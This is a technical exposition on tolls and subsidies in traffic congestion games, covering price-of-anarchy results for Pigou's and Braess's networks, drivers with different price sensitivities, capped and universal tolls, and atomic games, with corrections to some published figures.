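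If the tolls or subsidies on parallel roads all have the same money cap c, subsidies lose their advantage. Paying every driver c turns any tolls between 0 and c into subsidies between 0 and c, and charging every driver c does the reverse, so the best toll and the best subsidy produce the same traffic.

When routes consist of several roads, either tolls or subsidies can be more effective. Suppose that no toll or subsidy in Braess's network may exceed 1/4 per road. With tolls of 1/4 on the two congestible roads and on the link, drivers who take the link pay 3/4 and everybody else pays 1/4. The difference of 1/2 is just enough to keep drivers off the link, which produces the optimal flow. Subsidies help only on the two slow roads, and each driver on the original routes uses only one of those, so they receive at most 1/4. Even with the full subsidy, half the drivers still take the link, and total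 latency is 1.625 instead of the optimal 1.5.

Subsidies do more than tolls under the same limit if road 2 of Pigou's network is made up of two stretches with latency 1/2 each. A subsidy of 1/4 on each stretch is enough to produce the optimal flow, but a toll of 1/4 on road 1 leaves three quarters of the traffic there. A cap proportional to latency avoids this problem, since dividing a road into stretches doesn't change the total incentive allowed on it.

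But such a cap can rule out an obvious remedy. In Braess's network the link takes no time, so the cap forbids any toll on it, whatever β is, even though a toll of 1/2 on the link alone would restore the optimal flow. The planner has to toll the congestible roads instead, which requires β to be at least 1. More generally, the cap allows the smallest tolls on the quickest roads, even if they cause long delays by leading traffic into a bottleneck.

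Some real limits are close to a share of latency. For example, a maximum toll per kilometre is roughly proportional to the time a road takes when empty, at least among roads with similar speeds, though it doesn't rise with congestion. Subsidies also have a natural limit at β = 1, above which the payment for using a road is worth more than the time it takes, and people could gain by driving in circles. Tolls have no such limit. A fixed budget for subsidies differs from these limits because total spending also depends on how many drivers collect the subsidy.

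Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer (2014), in *Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players*, argue that planners can usually toll only certain roads and want to keep those tolls within set amounts. So they study tolls with a preset maximum for each road, which can be zero. One of their examples is a fast lane that lets drivers bypass heavy traffic for a fee, as on a highway in Tel Aviv.

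Rescaling doesn't work under such restrictions, because it turns a toll on one road into subsidies on all the others. Whether a toll or a subsidy is better then depends on which roads the planner controls. In Pigou's network, a planner who can set an incentive only on road 1 needs a toll, because everybody already uses that road and a subsidy would change nothing. A planner who controls only road 2 needs a subsidy, because that road is empty and a toll would discourage people from using it.

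## What happens when drivers weigh money differently?

So far, every driver has weighed money against time in the same way. In reality, a $5 toll deters some people much more than others. Ferguson and colleagues therefore give each driver a price sensitivity s, so that an incentive τ on a road with latency ℓ leads to a perceived cost of

ℓ + s · τ.

Price sensitivity is the inverse of the value of time. If a driver with sensitivity 1 values an hour at $20, a driver with sensitivity 2 values it at $10. The planner knows only that every driver's sensitivity lies between a lower limit S_L and an upper limit S_U. The price of anarchy is now the worst ratio over all populations within these limits and all the networks in question.

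Suppose sensitivities in Pigou's network can range from 1/2 to 2. The planner either charges the marginal-cost toll of x on road 1 or pays the equivalent subsidy of 1/2 on road 2. If every driver has sensitivity 1, both split the traffic evenly. If every driver has sensitivity 1/2, the toll leaves 2/3 of the traffic on road 1 and the subsidy leaves slightly more, 3/4. If every driver has sensitivity 2, the toll leaves 1/3 on road 1, but the subsidy leaves none, because these drivers feel that a payment of 1/2 makes up for the whole travel time of 1 on road 2. Total latency is then 1, the same as with no toll or subsidy.

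Drivers who weigh money differently can still produce the optimal flow. Suppose half the drivers have sensitivity 1/2 and half have sensitivity 2. Under either incentive, the half that cares more about money takes road 2 and the rest take road 1, which is optimal. The trouble comes when the planner doesn't know the drivers' sensitivities. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, cite earlier research showing that a planner who knows the network and every driver's sensitivity can always find fixed tolls that produce the optimal flow.

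### A network with two origins

Ferguson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the two-origin network for which they used λ = 1/3. Half a unit of traffic travels from each origin to a shared destination. The direct road from the first origin has latency 4f², and the one from the second has latency 2f. Either group can instead take a detour with a constant latency of 1. Without incentives, nobody uses the detour, and the price of anarchy is 1.465.

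Ferguson and colleagues then give drivers from the first origin a sensitivity of 2 and those from the second a sensitivity of 1/2. The marginal-cost toll, which would be optimal if everyone had sensitivity 1, still does well, with a price of anarchy of about 1.04. They report about 1.32 for the nominally equivalent subsidy, which therefore loses most of its benefit.

The subsidy pays 2/3 to anyone who takes the detour. Drivers from the first origin value this at 4/3, which is more than the detour's travel time, so they all take it and leave their direct road empty. Drivers from the second origin value it at only 1/3, so too few of them take the detour. The price of anarchy under the subsidy seems to be about 1.35, slightly worse than the published figure. Ferguson and colleagues put 0.363 units of traffic on the second direct road, but the perceived costs of that road and the detour, 5f/3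 and 2/3, are equal when the traffic f on the road is 0.4.

### Why rescaling makes incentives fragile

The rescaled mechanisms T_λ = λT + (λ − 1)ℓ all produce the same traffic when everyone has sensitivity 1. Here is how they compare in Pigou's network when T is the marginal-cost toll and sensitivities range from 1/2 to 2:

| λ | Road 1 | Road 2 | Share on road 1 if all have s = 1/2 | Share on road 1 if all have s = 2 | Worst ratio |
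|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | toll 3x | toll 1 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 1.013 |
| 1 | toll x | nothing | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.037 |
| 3/4 | toll x/2 | subsidy 1/4 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 1.083 |
| 1/2 | nothing | subsidy 1/2 | 0.750 | 0 | 1.333 |
| 1/4 | subsidy x/2 | subsidy 3/4 | 0.833 | 0 | 1.333 |

Drivers' sensitivity to money matters less as the planner charges more. Ferguson and colleagues prove that, for any incentive mechanism T, the price of anarchy of T_λ over a range of sensitivities never rises as λ grows. Subsidies have a lower λ than the tolls they replace, so they can't be more robust than those tolls.

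The proof takes a Nash flow under T and finds a population that would produce the same flow under T_λ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

1. Under T, a driver with sensitivity s perceives a cost of ℓ + sτ on each road.
2. Replace this driver with one whose sensitivity is ŝ = s/(λ + (1 − λ)s). Under T_λ, the new driver perceives ℓ + ŝ(λτ + (λ − 1)ℓ), which equals λ/(λ + (1 − λ)s) times ℓ + sτ.
3. This factor is positive and the same on every road, so the new driver ranks all routes exactly as the old one did. If every driver is replaced in this way, the flow remains a Nash flow.
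4. The new sensitivity ŝ always lies between s and 1. If the range includes 1, ŝ is therefore within the range too. T_λ can produce every flow that T can, including the worst one.

With λ = 1/2, sensitivities of 1/2 and 2 under the toll correspond to 2/3 and 4/3 under the subsidy. Drivers with sensitivities between 2/3 and 4/3 therefore make all the same mistakes under the subsidy as drivers between 1/2 and 2 make under the toll, and including drivers outside the narrower range can only add to those mistakes. For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, the subsidy has the same effect as the marginal-cost toll has for sensitivities from 1/3 to infinity.

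A subsidy offsets most of the travel time in the perceived cost, so a modest error in the payment is large relative to the rest. If drivers have a sensitivity of 1.2 instead of 1, the perceived cost of road 2 under the subsidy falls 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4. The same error raises the perceived cost of road 1 under the toll by only 10%, from 2x to 2.2x.

The fourth step requires the nominal sensitivity of 1 to lie within the range. Ferguson and colleagues try to avoid this condition by changing the unit of money so that S_L = 1. But the change also alters which subsidy is nominally equivalent to which toll, so the result doesn't apply to the original subsidy and toll.

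It can fail without the condition. Suppose everyone in Pigou's network has sensitivity 2, and compare a toll of x/4 on road 1 with its nominally equivalent subsidy of 1/5 on road 2. The toll leaves 2/3 of the traffic on road 1, for a ratio of 1.037, while the subsidy leaves 0.6, for a ratio of 1.013. Both incentives are too weak, so the subsidy's stronger reaction to sensitivity helps here. A planner who has some idea of the typical driver's sensitivity can avoid this case by choosing the unit of money so that such a driver has sensitivity 1.

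### Caps that are equally good for identical drivers

Ferguson and colleagues use the lemma to compare the best toll with the best subsidy, each under its own cap. They choose the caps so that both have the same price of anarchy when all drivers have sensitivity 1. When sensitivities vary, the best subsidy's price of anarchy is at least as high as the best toll's.

To prove this, they turn the best subsidy for the varied population into a nominally equivalent toll. By the lemma, this toll does at least as well as the subsidy, and the best toll under the cap does at least as well as this toll. The subsidy is strictly worse if a wider range of sensitivities always worsens the best available guarantee, which they say holds for polynomial latency functions, among others.

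The gap depends on the caps. On parallel roads with affine latencies, all in use before any incentives, a subsidy capped at 0.3 and a toll capped at about 0.43 both guarantee 1.053 for identical drivers. If drivers' sensitivities range from 1/2 to 2, the guarantees are 1.163 for the subsidy and 1.140 for the toll. With the subsidy capped at 0.5 and the toll at 1, both guarantee 1 for identical drivers, but for the same range of sensitivities the guarantees are 1.120 for the subsidy and 1.037 for the toll.

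The proof works only for subsidy caps below 1, which keep every subsidy smaller than the delay. A subsidy as large as the delay or larger reduces a road's perceived cost to zero or below for a driver with sensitivity 1, and multiplying that cost by a positive λ can't turn the subsidy into a toll.

This gap in the proof matters because large subsidies can be as robust as tolls. On parallel roads, a planner who knows the layout can turn any toll into a subsidy by also paying every driver the same amount, which leaves their route choices unchanged whatever their sensitivities. In Pigou's network, the toll of x on road 1 becomes a subsidy of 1 − x on road 1 and 1 on road 2. For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, its worst ratio is 1.037, the same as the toll's. But the payment on road 1 exceeds the travel time whenever x is below 1/2, and since that road takes no time when empty, no cap proportional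 to latency would permit the subsidy. A large enough cap could permit such a subsidy on roads that take some time even when empty.

### The best marginal-cost toll for an unknown population

In *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Brown and Marden study how to set tolls on parallel roads with affine latencies when the planner doesn't know how sensitive drivers are to tolls. They multiply the marginal-cost toll by a constant κ, so each road has a toll of κaf, and find the κ that gives the best guarantee.

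If everyone has sensitivity s, the perceived cost of a road is (1 + κs)af + b, which ranks the roads in the same order as

af + zb, where z = 1/(1 + κs).

Without a toll, z = 1. The optimal flow needs z = 1/2, so that congestion counts double. Brown and Marden show that if every road is in use without tolls, total latency equals

L − z(1 − z)Θ,

where L is the total latency without tolls and Θ depends only on the network. In Pigou's network, L and Θ are both 1 and z is the share of traffic on road 1. In any such network, the price of anarchy without tolls is at most 4/3, which means that Θ is at most L. It follows that the ratio is never more than

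4/3 · (1 − z(1 − z)),

so Pigou's network is again the worst case.

The planner therefore wants z to stay near 1/2 over the whole range. If κ is too small, insensitive drivers hardly react, and if it is too large, sensitive drivers overreact. The best choice is κ = 1/√(S_L S_U), which leaves z equally far from 1/2 at the two ends. With q = S_L/S_U, the guarantee is

4/3 · (1 − √q/(1 + √q)²).

For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, κ is 1 and the guarantee is 1.037. Even if the most sensitive driver cares ten times as much about money as the least sensitive, the waste is at most about 9%, compared with 33% without tolls.

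A mixed population can't do worse than a uniform one whose sensitivity the planner has misjudged. Brown and Marden show that, under these tolls, drivers who care less about money take roads that are quicker when empty. Any resulting flow on n roads could also come from a population with only n − 1 different sensitivities, each belonging to drivers who are indifferent between two neighbouring roads. Total latency is a convex function of the corresponding values of z, so it is highest when every driver's sensitivity is at one end of the range, S_L or S_U. For κ up to 1/√(S_L S_U), the worst of these populations is the one in which everybody has sensitivity S_L.

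The condition that every road be in use before the toll rules out networks with slow roads that drivers should avoid. Suppose one road has latency x and another always takes 2. Selfish drivers all take the first road, which is optimal. If they have sensitivity 2, the marginal-cost toll moves a third of them onto the slow road and raises total latency from 1 to 1.11. A subsidy of b/2 on the slow road doubles total latency, because that road then seems free and everybody takes it. Brown and Marden suggest putting a prohibitive toll on such a road to effectively close it. A planner who uses subsidies could pay nothing there but, like one who uses tolls, would have to know that the road should stay empty. Pigou's own network meets the condition only in the limit, as traffic falls toward one unit from above. With slightly more than one unit, a few drivers use road 2 from the start.

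Ferguson and colleagues also give a formula for the subsidy that is nominally equivalent to this toll. When S_L S_U = 1, the subsidy is b/2. For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, their formula gives a price of anarchy of about 1.07, but the true value is at least 4/3, which is the ratio in Pigou's network when everyone has sensitivity 2. The error arises because the derivation rescales the sensitivities so that the highest is 1 but doesn't adjust the payment to match, and it remains in the accepted version of the paper. It also affects narrower ranges. Between 0.8 and 1.25, the formula gives 1.012, while Pigou's network has a ratio of 1.021 if everyone has sensitivity 1.25. In both cases the subsidy is worse than the toll, as the lemma implies, but by more than the formula indicates.

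### Tolls and subsidies under the same cap

When drivers weigh money differently, subsidies still have an advantage over tolls under a shared cap, but they are also less robust, so either can perform better. Ferguson and colleagues worked out when each does, again for parallel roads that have affine latencies and are all in use without incentives. They consider incentives of the form k₁af + k₂b and choose the unit of money so that S_L S_U = 1.

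The best toll, which they take from Brown and Marden, is βaf for caps up to 1. For larger caps it also charges for the fixed part of the travel time, with

k₂ = (β² − 1)/(S_L + S_U + 2β).

Restricting tolls to this form does not weaken the best guarantee the planner can achieve. Brown and Marden show that any network-agnostic toll with a better guarantee would have to charge more on every road at every level of traffic. The best toll of this form already reaches the cap on roads that take no time when empty, so a higher toll would exceed the cap there.

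The best subsidy is βb until the cap reaches 1/(S_L + S_U). After that, it stays at b/(S_L + S_U) however much the planner may spend. For the range from 1/2 to 2, this limit is 0.4:

| Cap β | Best toll | Best subsidy | Price of anarchy, toll | Price of anarchy, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1af | 0.1b | 1.273 | 1.270 |
| 0.3 | 0.3af | 0.3b | 1.182 | 1.163 |
| 0.4 | 0.4af | 0.4b | 1.148 | 1.120 |
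| 0.5 | 0.5af | 0.4b | 1.120 | 1.120 |
| 1 | af | 0.4b | 1.037 | 1.120 |
| 2 | 2af + 0.46b | 0.4b | 1.018 | 1.120 |

The two guarantees are equal at β = 1/S_U, which is 0.5 here. The subsidy is better below that cap and the toll is better above it.

With a subsidy of kb, drivers act as if the cost of a road were af + (1 − ks)b, so now z = 1 − ks. At k = 0.4, z is 0.8 for the least sensitive drivers and 0.2 for the most sensitive, both 0.3 away from the ideal value of 1/2. The guarantee stops improving at this point because it depends on whichever group is further from 1/2, and a larger subsidy would bring the least sensitive drivers closer but push the most sensitive further away. In general, the two groups are equally far from 1/2 when k = 1/(S_L + S_U).

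Under a toll, z = 1/(1 + κs) also falls as drivers become more sensitive, but it levels off and never reaches zero. For caps above 1, the charge on the fixed part makes z = (1 + k₂s)/(1 + βs), which varies even less with s. At β = 2, z lies between 0.38 and 0.62 over the whole range of s.

The limit of 1.12 isn't peculiar to subsidies. Brown and Marden prove that fixed tolls, which don't vary with traffic, can't guarantee anything better than

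4/3 · (1 − q/(1 + q)²)

when sensitivities are unknown, even if the planner designs them for a particular network. For q = 1/4 this is 1.12 again. The subsidy 0.4b is also a fixed payment, and in Pigou's network a fixed toll of 0.4 on road 1 would have exactly the same effect on every driver.

A toll that rises with traffic is partly self-correcting. If sensitive drivers leave road 1, its toll falls and some of them return. A subsidy of the form k₁af has the opposite effect because it pays more on a congested road than on an empty one. This is why the best subsidy never includes such a term and must stay fixed.

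The wider the range of sensitivities, the smaller the cap at which tolls overtake subsidies:

| Range of sensitivities | Cap at which the subsidy stops improving | Cap at which the toll overtakes it | Best guarantee, subsidy | Guarantee, toll capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.016 | 1.004 |
| 0.67 to 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 1.049 | 1.013 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.120 | 1.037 |
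| 0.33 to 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.213 | 1.083 |

When drivers differ little in how much they care about money, neither incentive wastes much, and a planner with a tight cap should prefer the subsidy. With a cap of 0.4, the subsidy remains better until the most sensitive driver cares 6.25 times as much about money as the least sensitive. Tolls are more robust to differences between drivers, but the planner must be able to charge fairly high tolls to benefit from that robustness.

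Two incentives with the same guarantee can also perform differently depending on how sensitive drivers actually are to money. With a cap of 0.5 and sensitivities between 1/2 and 2, both incentives have a ratio of 1.12 in Pigou's network if everyone has sensitivity 1/2. If everyone has sensitivity 1, the subsidy does better, with a ratio of 1.013 against the toll's 1.037. But if everyone has sensitivity 2, the toll produces the optimal flow, while the subsidy's ratio is again 1.12. A planner who suspects that drivers care more about money than estimated therefore has reason to choose the toll even when the guarantees are equal.

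## Can unlimited incentives cancel the differences between drivers?

As the cap on incentives rose, tolls kept improving, while subsidies soon stopped improving. Without a cap, tolls can bring the price of anarchy as close to 1 as the planner likes, even if the planner doesn't know how much each driver cares about money. Subsidies can't do this if the planner must set them road by road without knowing the network, but they can on many networks that the planner does know.

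### Tolls that outweigh travel time

Brown and Marden propose a "universal" toll of

κ(ℓ + fℓ′),

where κ is a number that the planner chooses. The bracket is the marginal cost of the road: a user's own travel time plus the delay they impose on others. A driver with sensitivity s perceives a cost of ℓ + κs(ℓ + fℓ′). Dividing by 1 + κs doesn't change how the driver ranks routes, and it leaves

ℓ + γfℓ′, where γ = κs/(1 + κs).

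The driver therefore behaves like someone who has sensitivity γ and pays the ordinary marginal-cost toll. As κ grows, γ approaches 1 for every driver, whatever their s. Money then matters so much more than time that all drivers rank routes by toll alone. Since routes with lower marginal cost have lower tolls, drivers end up ranking routes by marginal cost, as the optimal flow requires.

In Pigou's network the universal toll is 2κx on road 1 and κ on road 2. For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, it has these effects:

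| κ | Share on road 1 if all have s = 1/2 | Share on road 1 if all have s = 2 | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 1.021 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.512 | 1.003 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 1.00003 |

Every driver pays roughly κ, although no trip takes longer than 1. At κ = 10, the charge is about ten times the value of the time spent on the longest possible trip, at the planner's nominal rate. In an earlier version of their paper, Brown and Marden tried sensitivities from 1 to 10 on the same network and found that the price of anarchy was well below 1.01 by κ = 10.

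A planner with more information can charge lower tolls. On parallel roads with affine latencies, the universal toll with κ = 1 never exceeds twice a road's latency and guarantees 1.083 when drivers' sensitivities range from 1/2 to 2. The best toll under the same cap guarantees 1.018.

Ferguson and colleagues reach the same limit by rescaling. They had shown that the price of anarchy of T_λ = λT + (λ − 1)ℓ never rises as λ grows. If T is the marginal-cost toll, T_λ differs from the universal toll with κ = λ by only ℓ. Under T_λ, a driver with sensitivity s behaves like one with sensitivity λs/(1 − s + λs) under T. Sensitivities from 1/2 to 2 therefore shrink to a range of 0.91 to 1.05 with λ = 10, and 0.990 to 1.005 with λ = 100.

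Their Theorem 2 is more general. With large enough tolls, a planner can bring the price-of-anarchy guarantee for differing drivers as close as desired to the best guarantee any mechanism achieves for identical drivers, even if that best guarantee is above 1. If latency functions are convex, so that each extra car adds at least as much delay as the last, the guarantee for differing drivers approaches 1 as tolls grow.

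### How large must the toll be?

If all drivers share the same unknown sensitivity of at least S_L, Brown and Marden bound the price of anarchy by 1 + 1/(κS_L) in every network. For mixed populations, they prove only that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in each network, possibly at different rates. But a similar bound also holds for mixed populations. Let f and g be the traffic on a road in the Nash flow and the optimal flow, respectively, with marginal costs measured in the Nash flow.

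1. Dividing a driver's perceived cost by κs gives the marginal cost of the route plus its latency divided by κs. The driver chose the cheapest route by this measure. Its marginal cost can therefore exceed that of the driver's route in the optimal flow by at most the latency of that other route, divided by κS_L.
2. Adding up over all drivers, moving everybody to the optimal flow would reduce the sum of their marginal costs by at most the sum of g · ℓ(f) over the roads, divided by κS_L. With convex latency functions, the saving in total latency is no larger than this reduction.
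3. On each road, g · ℓ(f) is at most f · ℓ(f) + g · ℓ(g). The saving is therefore at most the total latencies of the two flows added together, divided by κS_L. Rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most (κS_L + 1)/(κS_L − 1), provided that κS_L is above 1.

With κS_L = 100, waste is at most about 2% in any network. The bound depends only on the drivers who care least about money. If some drivers don't care about money at all, S_L is 0 and no toll can influence them.

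Raising a cap toward infinity isn't always equivalent to removing it. Ferguson and colleagues state Theorem 2 for a cap β, measured as a multiple of latency, that tends to infinity. This limit works for polynomials up to a fixed degree, but not if latency can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic. Suppose two roads have latencies x^p and 1 + β. No toll capped at β moves drivers with sensitivity 1 off the first road, and the waste grows without limit as p increases. The universal toll avoids this problem because it can be any multiple of the latency.

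Any particular toll can still do some harm. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, prove that if networks are complex enough and drivers diverse enough, any network-agnostic toll that improves traffic on one network worsens it on another. Parallel roads are an exception, and the tolls that do no harm there are generalised marginal-cost tolls. With κS_L = 100, the bound above limits the increase in total latency from the universal toll to about 2% in a network that works perfectly without it.

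### Why large subsidies fail

Ferguson and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that no network-agnostic subsidy can match this result. The best guarantee stays above 1 however much the planner spends. The theorem covers any family of networks with convex latency functions in which at least one network is inefficient without incentives and any latency function can be multiplied by any positive number.

The proof starts from the fact that a subsidy can make drivers with different sensitivities behave alike only if the payments are large enough to outweigh travel time, as the universal toll is. Drivers then rank routes by payment alone, so payments must be smaller on roads with higher marginal costs and equal on roads with equal marginal costs.

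The payment must also be additive. A planner who sets incentives road by road can't tell whether a stretch of road is one road or two joined end to end, so the total payment should be the same either way. The payment on a road with latency ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ must therefore equal the sum of the payments on roads with latencies ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. In particular, halving a road's latency function must halve its payment.

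But halving the latency function also halves the marginal cost, and a road with a lower marginal cost should carry a larger subsidy. A positive subsidy that halves with the latency function cannot also increase.

Ferguson and colleagues derive the contradiction from a network with two parallel roads that share one unit of traffic. Each road's latency equals the traffic f on it. The optimal flow splits the traffic evenly, so both roads have a marginal cost of 1 and drivers must receive the same payment P on either. If the latency function of road 2 is halved, the optimal flow puts 1/3 of the traffic on road 1 and 2/3 on road 2. Both marginal costs are then 2/3, so the payments should again be equal. But the payment on road 1 must be above P, because its marginal cost has fallen from 1 to 2/3. With its old latency function, road 2 would have a marginal cost of 4/3 at this traffic and a payment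 below P. Halving the function halves that payment, to less than P/2. The payment on road 1 is therefore more than twice the payment on road 2, and drivers who look only at money crowd onto road 1.

Tolls avoid the problem because halving a road's latency function halves both its toll and its marginal cost, and a road with a lower marginal cost should have a lower toll. The subsidy b/2 produces the optimal flow for drivers with sensitivity 1 only because it is small enough for them to weigh it against travel time, whereas a driver who considered only the money would go wherever b is largest.

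### How far does the impossibility reach?

On parallel roads, paying every driver a fixed amount K can turn the universal toll into a subsidy without changing anyone's choice of road. In Pigou's network with κ = 10, the tolls are 20x and 10. With K = 20, the planner pays 20 − 20x on road 1 and 10 on road 2. The worst ratio for sensitivities from 1/2 to 2 is 1.003, the same as for the toll. Every driver receives about 10 instead of paying about 10.

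This subsidy is network-agnostic because it needs only the road's own latency function and the number K. The theorem doesn't exclude it, for two reasons. First, parallel networks have no roads joined end to end, so the payment doesn't have to be additive. Second, K must be at least as large as the largest possible toll, which requires a limit on how slow roads can get, whereas the theorem allows latency functions to be scaled up indefinitely.

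If roads can be arbitrarily slow, no network-agnostic subsidy can bring the guarantee close to 1, even on parallel roads. To make insensitive and sensitive drivers behave alike, the payment has to fall sharply whenever a road becomes slightly slower. However high the payment starts, it eventually reaches zero, and for any slower road it would have to become a toll.

The subsidy can be much cheaper if the planner knows the optimal flow. In Pigou's network, the planner could pay 1 on road 2, and 1 on road 1 as long as no more than half of the traffic uses road 1. Above that share, the payment on road 1 falls steadily and reaches zero at 0.55. For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, this produces exactly the same traffic as the universal toll with κ = 10, but nobody receives more than 1. The result depends on how sharply the difference between the two payments changes near the optimal flow. A planner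 who doesn't know the optimal flow has to make incentives change sharply at every level of traffic, which makes them large.

In other networks, paying K on every road would favour routes with more roads. A planner who knows the layout can avoid this by giving each junction a number that rises along every road by at least the largest possible toll on that road. The planner then pays drivers on each road the rise minus the toll, which is never negative. The rises along any route add up to the destination's number minus the origin's. They therefore add the same amount to every route between the same two places, even if there are many origins and destinations.

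In Braess's network with fixed tolls of 1/2 on the two congestible roads, the planner can number the origin 0, both midpoints 1/2 and the destination 1. This replaces the tolls with a subsidy of 1/2 on each of the two slow roads, and the link has no subsidy.

The numbering is impossible if roads form a loop, since numbers can't rise all the way around. The incentives around a loop must add up to the same total as the tolls, so any loop with a toll must keep a charge on at least one road. This includes every two-way street with a toll in either direction, since its two directions form a loop.

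The theorem thus rules out a subsidy that depends only on a road's own latency function and works no matter where the road is or how slow it is. But a planner who knows the network's layout and can limit the tolls can make subsidies as robust as tolls in any network without loops, though possibly at enormous expense. The theorem doesn't determine how close to 1 network-agnostic subsidies can get in general.

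### When the planner knows the drivers

If the planner knows both the network and how many drivers have each sensitivity, moderate fixed tolls are often enough. Suppose half the drivers in Pigou's network have sensitivity 1/2 and half have sensitivity 2. When traffic is evenly split, road 1 is quicker by 1/2. The less sensitive drivers will pay up to 1 to use it, and the more sensitive ones up to 1/4. Any fixed toll between 1/4 and 1 on road 1 therefore keeps the less sensitive drivers on road 1 and the more sensitive ones on road 2, which makes the optimal flow a Nash flow.

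Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, proved that such tolls exist in every network with one origin and one destination, as long as every driver cares at least a little about money. They imagine a planner who repeatedly raises tolls on roads with more than their optimal traffic and lowers them on roads with less, keeping every toll between zero and some maximum. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of tolls unchanged. Under those tolls, any road with too much traffic must have the maximum toll, and any road with too little must be free. If the maximum is high enough, every road must carry its optimal traffic, because otherwise drivers would be using very expensive roads while free alternatives had room.

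This argument doesn't show how to find the tolls. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, gave a constructive proof that also covers many origins and destinations. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004), in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, extended the result to many origins and destinations independently. The proofs use linear programming, and the main idea is to treat the optimal traffic on each road as a fixed number of places:

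1. Freeze every road's latency at its value in the optimal flow. Assign drivers to routes so that no road carries more than its optimal traffic, and so that the total value of their travel time is as low as possible. An hour counts for more if the driver values time more highly.
2. Each road's limit has a shadow price, which is the value of having slightly more room on that road. Charge this price as the toll.
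3. By linear-programming duality, every driver in this assignment is on a route that minimises their own travel time, converted into money, plus tolls. Nobody wants to switch.
4. If the drivers can't all complete their trips with less traffic on some road and no more on the others, every limit is reached exactly. The frozen latencies are then the true ones, and the assignment is a Nash flow.

In the Pigou example, the less sensitive drivers get the places on road 1 because they value time more. An extra place would go to a more sensitive driver, who would value it at 1/4, while removing a place would displace a less sensitive driver, who values it at 1. This gives the same range of tolls, from 1/4 to 1.

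Fleischer and colleagues show that tolls can produce any traffic pattern that meets the condition in step 4, not only the one with the lowest total latency. A planner could, for example, minimise the longest travel time instead. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, extend the approach to traffic that moves through the network over time, with tolls that also change over time. Such tolls can produce any traffic pattern of limited duration in which nobody continues past the destination, provided that all drivers share a destination and care only about travel time and money, and that every road takes some time to travel even when empty.

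The tolls may have to be large in complicated networks. Fleischer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the tolls that doesn't depend on the number of drivers but grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a result by Fleischer that the tolls are only proportional to the latency of the slowest route in simpler networks, which have a single origin and are built only by joining roads side by side or end to end.

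Subsidies can replace these fixed tolls in any network without loops, using the same numbering of junctions. In the Pigou example, a payment between 1/4 and 1 on road 2 works as well as a toll in that range on road 1. In Braess's network with the same mix of drivers, the less sensitive half require tolls of 1 on the congestible roads, or equivalent subsidies of 1 on each slow road. Rescaling wouldn't work here because these drivers value time at different rates.

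Both versions depend on the planner being right about the drivers. If the planner charges 1/4 in Pigou's network and every driver has sensitivity 1/2, seven eighths of the traffic stays on road 1 and the ratio is 1.19. If the planner charges 1 and every driver has sensitivity 2, road 1 is empty and the ratio is 4/3, as bad as with no toll. The equivalent subsidies on road 2 have the same effects.

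A planner can also learn the right tolls by trial and error. In *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022), the planner doesn't know how drivers value time and adjusts each road's toll using only the total traffic observed on the roads. Over many rounds, the average loss compared with the optimum and the average traffic in excess of the roads' capacities both tend to zero. But the method assumes that travel times don't depend on traffic, and the paper leaves the extension to congestion games for future work.

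## Do the results hold for a finite number of players?

The results so far assume that no single driver is large enough to affect anyone's travel time. That assumption doesn't fit a few haulage firms that share a narrow road or a few computers that share a server. In an atomic game, a finite number of users each add one unit of traffic to every road they take. The comparison between tolls and subsidies has the same result in these games, but the marginal-cost toll performs much worse, because it no longer guarantees the optimal flow and can even increase total latency.

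Users in an atomic game have to account for their own effect on latency. If f users are on a road, anyone who joins them faces a latency of ℓ(f + 1), not ℓ(f). An atomic game can also have several Nash flows with different total latencies, so it now matters that the price of anarchy is based on the worst of them.

### Ten users on two roads

Ferguson, Brown and Marden, in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, adapt Pigou's network to ten users. Road 1 has latency x/10 when x users take it, and road 2 always has latency 1. Without incentives, there is a Nash flow with all ten users on road 1 and total latency 10. There is another with nine users on road 1 and total latency 9.1, because the tenth user would still have latency 1 after switching to road 1. The optimal flow puts five users on each road and has total latency 7.5, so the price of anarchy is again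 4/3.

A toll of x/10 on road 1 leaves two Nash flows, one with five users on that road and one with four. A slightly lower toll of x/10 − ε, with ε between 0 and 1/10, removes the four-user flow. The perceived cost of road 1 is then x/5 − ε. With six or more users on road 1, this exceeds 1, the cost of road 2, so a user switches to road 2. With four or fewer, a user from road 2 can join at a cost of at most 1 − ε. The only remaining Nash flow has five users on each road. A subsidy of 1/2 − ε on road 2 has the same effect. Ferguson and colleagues print the toll as x/5 − ε, which appears to be a slip, since that toll would leave only three users on road 1.

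### Why the worst cases are larger

Selfish users waste much more in other atomic games. In one, three users share six resources, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, each with a latency equal to the number of people using it. User 1 can take either A1 and B1 or A2, A3 and B2, and the other users' options follow the same pattern in rotation.

In the optimal flow, everyone takes their own pair and has a latency of 2, for a total of 6. If everyone takes the other option, each A has two users and each B has one, so everyone has a latency of 5 and the total is 15. Anyone who switched back alone would be the third user of their own A and the second user of their own B, and would still have a latency of 5. This is therefore a Nash flow with 2.5 times the optimal total latency.

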